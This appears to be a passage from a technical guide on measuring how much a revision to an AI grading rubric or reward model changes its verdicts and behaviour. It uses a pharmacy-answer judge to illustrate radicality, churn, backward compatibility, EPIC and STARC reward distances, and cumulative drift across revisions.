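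In the medicine rubric, the new clause 4 lists five situations that need a referral and the new clause 1 adds a condition about age, which makes about six edits. Koppel and colleagues object to counting this way. If a rule lacks one condition that takes many lines to define, a method that minimises the number of additions would make several unrelated small repairs instead of restoring that condition. They therefore count the places repaired, which gives two for the medicine rubric.

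They also weight each place by how much the experts trusted it. The result is called radicality:

radicality = sum of −log p over the elements kept + sum of −log(1 − p) over the elements revised

Here p is the confidence that an element needs no repair, which PTR also uses as its starting point for assigning blame. Suppose that, before the revision, the pharmacists gave clause 2 a confidence of 0.95, clauses 3 and 5 a confidence of 0.9 each, and clauses 1 and 4 a confidence of 0.6 each. With natural logarithms, the results are:

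| Clauses rewritten | Calculation | Radicality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 + (2 × 0.105) + (2 × 0.511) | 1.28 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.051 + (2 × 0.105) + (2 × 0.916) | 2.09 |
| 2 only | 2.996 + (2 × 0.105) + (2 × 0.511) | 4.23 |

Rewriting the two doubted clauses, 1 and 4, is less radical than rewriting only clause 2, the most trusted one. A revision's radicality is minus the logarithm of the chance that the clauses it rewrites are the only faulty ones. If faults in different clauses are independent, that chance is 12% for clauses 1 and 4 and 1.5% for clause 2.

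Rewriting a clause held with confidence p adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the total, which is 0.41 when p is 0.6 and 2.94 when p is 0.95. When p is 0.5, rewriting the clause adds nothing, and when p is below 0.5, it lowers the total. When p is 1, the amount added is infinite, so the clause can't be rewritten.

Koppel and colleagues designed radicality to balance changes in the text against changes in the verdicts. A program that only minimises changes to the text tends to edit rules near the final conclusion, where one small edit can affect many cases. If it only minimised changed verdicts, it would add the right answers for the misjudged examples as special cases, which wouldn't help with any other case.

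When they knew the correct theory, they divided the radicality of PTR's repair by the radicality of restoring that theory. A ratio above 1 meant that PTR had over-revised. The medicine team doesn't know the correct rubric, but it could test its editing method similarly by damaging two clauses of a trusted rubric and measuring how much of the rubric the method changes to repair them.

Radicality doesn't measure how much a clause changed. Revising clause 4 contributes 0.92 whether the team adds a narrow exception or reverses the whole clause. Radicality also leaves out changes outside the rubric, such as the new judge prompt in the medicine revision, which can change verdicts by itself.

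Another weakness of edit counts is that they are the same in both directions. *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, 1999) studies how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, and allows the distance from one state to another to differ from the distance back. This makes sense if distance represents the difficulty of a change. Deleting clause 2 is easy, but restoring it later requires someone to notice that it is missing.

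### Changes to verdicts

In the medicine test, the revision changed 12 of 100 verdicts, correcting 9 and making 3 wrong. Its regression rate, the share of previously correct verdicts that became wrong, was 3/85, or 3.5%.

The flips, the net gain and the regressions are related:

flips = net gain + (2 × regressions)

Here, 12 flips = 6 net corrections + (2 × 3 regressions). Each regression cancels one corrected verdict, so half of the flips brought no net gain in accuracy. This formula applies only to pass-or-fail verdicts, because on a scale from 1 to 5 a verdict can also move from one wrong score to another.

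*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) calls the flip rate "churn". In its example, a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. Churn could be as low as 1%, if the new model only fixes old errors, or as high as 19%, if it fixes all of them and makes new errors on 9% of examples. Labelling 10 of the changed predictions is enough to show an improvement at 1% churn, but it takes almost 1,000 labels at 19%, because only 10 in 19 changes are improvements.

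Measuring churn requires no labels, so the medicine team can run both versions on thousands of new answers. It should also run the old version twice on the same answers. If those two runs disagree on 4 verdicts in 100, the 12 flips overstate the effect of the revision.

Regressions can do more harm than their number suggests, because people learn when to trust a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them.

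They tested this with a game in which online workers checked objects for defects with the help of an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the game compute the answer, for no gain or loss. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average, and workers could profit only by learning when it made mistakes.

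Halfway through the 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better than with no update if the updated adviser made no new errors. If it made errors on different kinds of objects, they did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it. The game was artificial and the penalty for mistakes was high, so the size of the effect may differ for pharmacists.

Bansal and colleagues define compatibility as the share of the old system's correct recommendations that the new one also gets right. For the medicine revision, it is 82 / 85, or 96.5%. But this average hides a large difference between good and bad answers:

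| | Right before | Still right | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 76 | 75 | 99% |
| Bad answers | 9 | 7 | 78% |

A pharmacist who reads only the answers the judge fails would never see the two bad answers that now pass, including the one about paracetamol for a heavy drinker. Nine cases are too few for a precise rate, but the team should still report compatibility separately for bad answers.

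Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

Flip rates can also miss changes in the reason for a verdict. If an answer that used to fail for a dangerous dose now fails for a missing warning, the verdict hasn't flipped, so the team should also count flips for each clause.

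### Distances between reward models

Raw scores from two reward models aren't directly comparable, because preferences depend only on score differences, and the two models' scores can differ by a separate constant for each question. Suppose an old reward model and two revisions score three answers to each of two questions:

| | Old | Revision X | Revision Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: answers A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3 |
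| Question 2: answers D, E, F | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Distance from old, using raw scores | | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Distance after subtracting each question's average | | 0 | 0.35 |

The distance between the two sets of scores is √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is their correlation. It is 0 when the scores are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated. On raw scores, revision X looks like the larger change, though it ranks every answer as before. Subtracting each question's average score shows that only revision Y changed a preference.

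Raw correlation can also overstate how much two models agree. If both score answers to easy questions much higher than answers to hard ones, their scores will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which answer to each question is best.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a general version called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for tasks with many steps. In such tasks, a reward can include a bonus for entering a situation that it takes back on leaving. This is called potential shaping, and it doesn't change which policy is best. EPIC removes it by replacing the reward for each step with

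R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The step goes from situation s to s′ through action a, and γ is the discount on later rewards. S and S′ are situations and A is an action, all drawn at random from distributions the team chooses. EPIC then calculates the correlation and distance as above. For an assistant that gives one answer per question, subtracting each question's average reward serves the same purpose.

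As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, EPIC ignores scale as well as shifts and shaping. A team training a language model still needs to check the scale, because doubling every score raises a 73% preference to 88% under the Bradley-Terry model, even though the EPIC distance between the old and new scores is zero. If training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, so the policy moves further.

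EPIC distances predicted training results fairly well in a simulated maze. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies that scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. Two other learned rewards, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies that scored −27 and −31.

However, the result depends on the data. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from a random policy and almost zero on data from an expert policy, because neither policy visited that spot often. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30. For the medicine assistant, the team should therefore measure distance on data that includes answers from the old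 and new policies and some deliberately bad answers, such as ones that confidently recommend an overdose.

EPIC also averages over combinations of situations that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The version for single answers avoids this problem if the team uses only real question-answer pairs.

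Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that take account of how actions lead to new situations. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it has three steps:

1. Adjust each reward to remove potential shaping and any differences in how it divides an action's expected reward among the possible next situations.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
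3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to use V(s), the average future reward that a fixed policy would collect from situation s, and replace the reward for each step with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where S′ is the next situation. For single answers, this again means subtracting each question's average. With the usual straight-line distance, revision Y is 0.71 from the old reward, exactly twice its EPIC distance.

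STARC and EPIC differ more on longer tasks. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss from following one reward instead of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives neither limit on that scale. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for the matching version of STARC.

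STARC distances estimated from samples can be too high. In a task with a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates were still in the right order, so a team can use them to compare revisions, with a harmless change as a baseline. Neither group tested its measure on language models.

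### Changes in behaviour

The most direct check is to compare the answers each reward selects. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the two rewards selected different answers to 80 of 200 questions, or 40%. The team can then describe how the two sets of answers differ, for example in length, how often they refer users to a pharmacist and how often they include a dose.

The same comparison works for policies trained on the old and new rewards. Training results vary by chance, so the comparison also needs two policies trained on the old reward with different random seeds. If those two differ in 15% of their referrals and the new policy differs from them in 18%, the revision probably accounts for little of the difference.

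Similar behaviour doesn't prove that two rewards are similar. Suppose the old reward ranks a correct dose first, no dose second and an overdose last, while the new one swaps the last two. Both select the correct dose whenever it is available, so the difference appears only on questions where all 16 answers get the dose wrong or leave it out. Gleave and colleagues use a similar example to argue for comparing rewards directly.

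A bad reward can also go unnoticed if it is judged by the policy trained alongside it. In the maze experiment, the policies trained alongside the two worst learned rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, while policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31, as reported above. The team should therefore train fresh policies for the comparison. Even then, poor behaviour may come from failed training rather than the reward.

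### Small changes over many rounds

A series of small revisions can change a rubric a lot. Suppose a team revises its rubric five times, and each revision corrects 3 verdicts in 100 and makes 2 correct ones wrong. If no verdict changes more than once, 25 verdicts in 100 will have changed after the fifth revision.

| | Latest version against the previous one | Fifth revision against the original |
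|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flipped | 5% | 25% |
| Originally correct verdicts lost | 2 | 10 of 85 |
| Gain in accuracy | 1 point | 5 points |

If the team compares each version only with the previous one, it never sees more than 5% of verdicts change. The regression rate also never exceeds 2.4%, because a verdict broken in the first round counts as an old error in the second. Only a comparison with the original shows that the rubric has lost nearly 12% of its correct verdicts. The team still needs the comparison with the previous version to see which revision caused a new error.

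Adding up the changes from each round can overstate how far the criteria have moved from the original, because later revisions may undo earlier ones. Flip rates and EPIC distances both obey the triangle inequality, so the total distance is at most the sum of the steps and may be much smaller. After five revisions with an EPIC distance of 0.05 each, the result could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 from the original.

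Cormier and colleagues studied a chain of 30 models, each trained to stay close to the one before, to test whether repeating this would lower accuracy or stop reducing churn. But they plotted churn only between neighbouring models, so the results don't show how far the last model had moved from the first.

For its own comparison, the medicine team can keep a fixed set of 1,000 unlabelled answers and run every version of the rubric on it, including the original. To do this, it should keep the original judge model and settings as well as the original rubric. Nobody should use the fixed set to write revisions. The team also needs a fresh sample each time, because users' questions will change and the fixed set will become less representative of them.

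### Limits on movement

A team could reject any revision that flips too many of the original's verdicts, but this limit can block necessary repairs. A perfect revision of the medicine rubric would flip 15 of the 100 test verdicts, so a 10% limit would rule it out. If the original had been right on only 60 answers, a revision would have to flip at least 30 verdicts to get 90 right.

It makes more sense to limit regressions, since a revision can correct any number of errors without losing a correct verdict. Bansal and colleagues do this in training by adding a penalty:

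new loss = usual loss + λ × usual loss on cases the old model got right

A higher λ penalises new errors more heavily. In the researchers' tests, compatibility could often rise with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. They also considered penalising every difference from the old model's predictions, but this encourages the new model to copy old mistakes. The λ₁ penalty in PBRR similarly protects pairs that the old reward ranked correctly.

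Cormier and colleagues instead train the new model towards a mixture of the correct label and the old model's prediction when the old model is right. Giving more weight to the old prediction reduces churn but also makes the new model less responsive to good changes.

Radicality allows large corrections where experts already had doubts. If the pharmacists had given all five clauses a confidence of 0.5, rewriting the whole rubric would be no more radical than keeping it. The team has to record these confidences before it sees the proposed revision, because otherwise it could lower them to justify any change.

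None of these measures show whether a change from the original is an improvement, so the team should treat exceeding a limit on total movement as a reason for review, not as an automatic ban. For example, once 15% of verdicts differ from the original, pharmacists could read a sample of the changed verdicts alongside a written statement of each clause's purpose. If they approve the changes, the current version can become the new baseline for the limit, but the team should keep comparing later versions with the original. The limit should be stricter for bad answers that the original caught, with a pharmacist reviewing every one that now passes.
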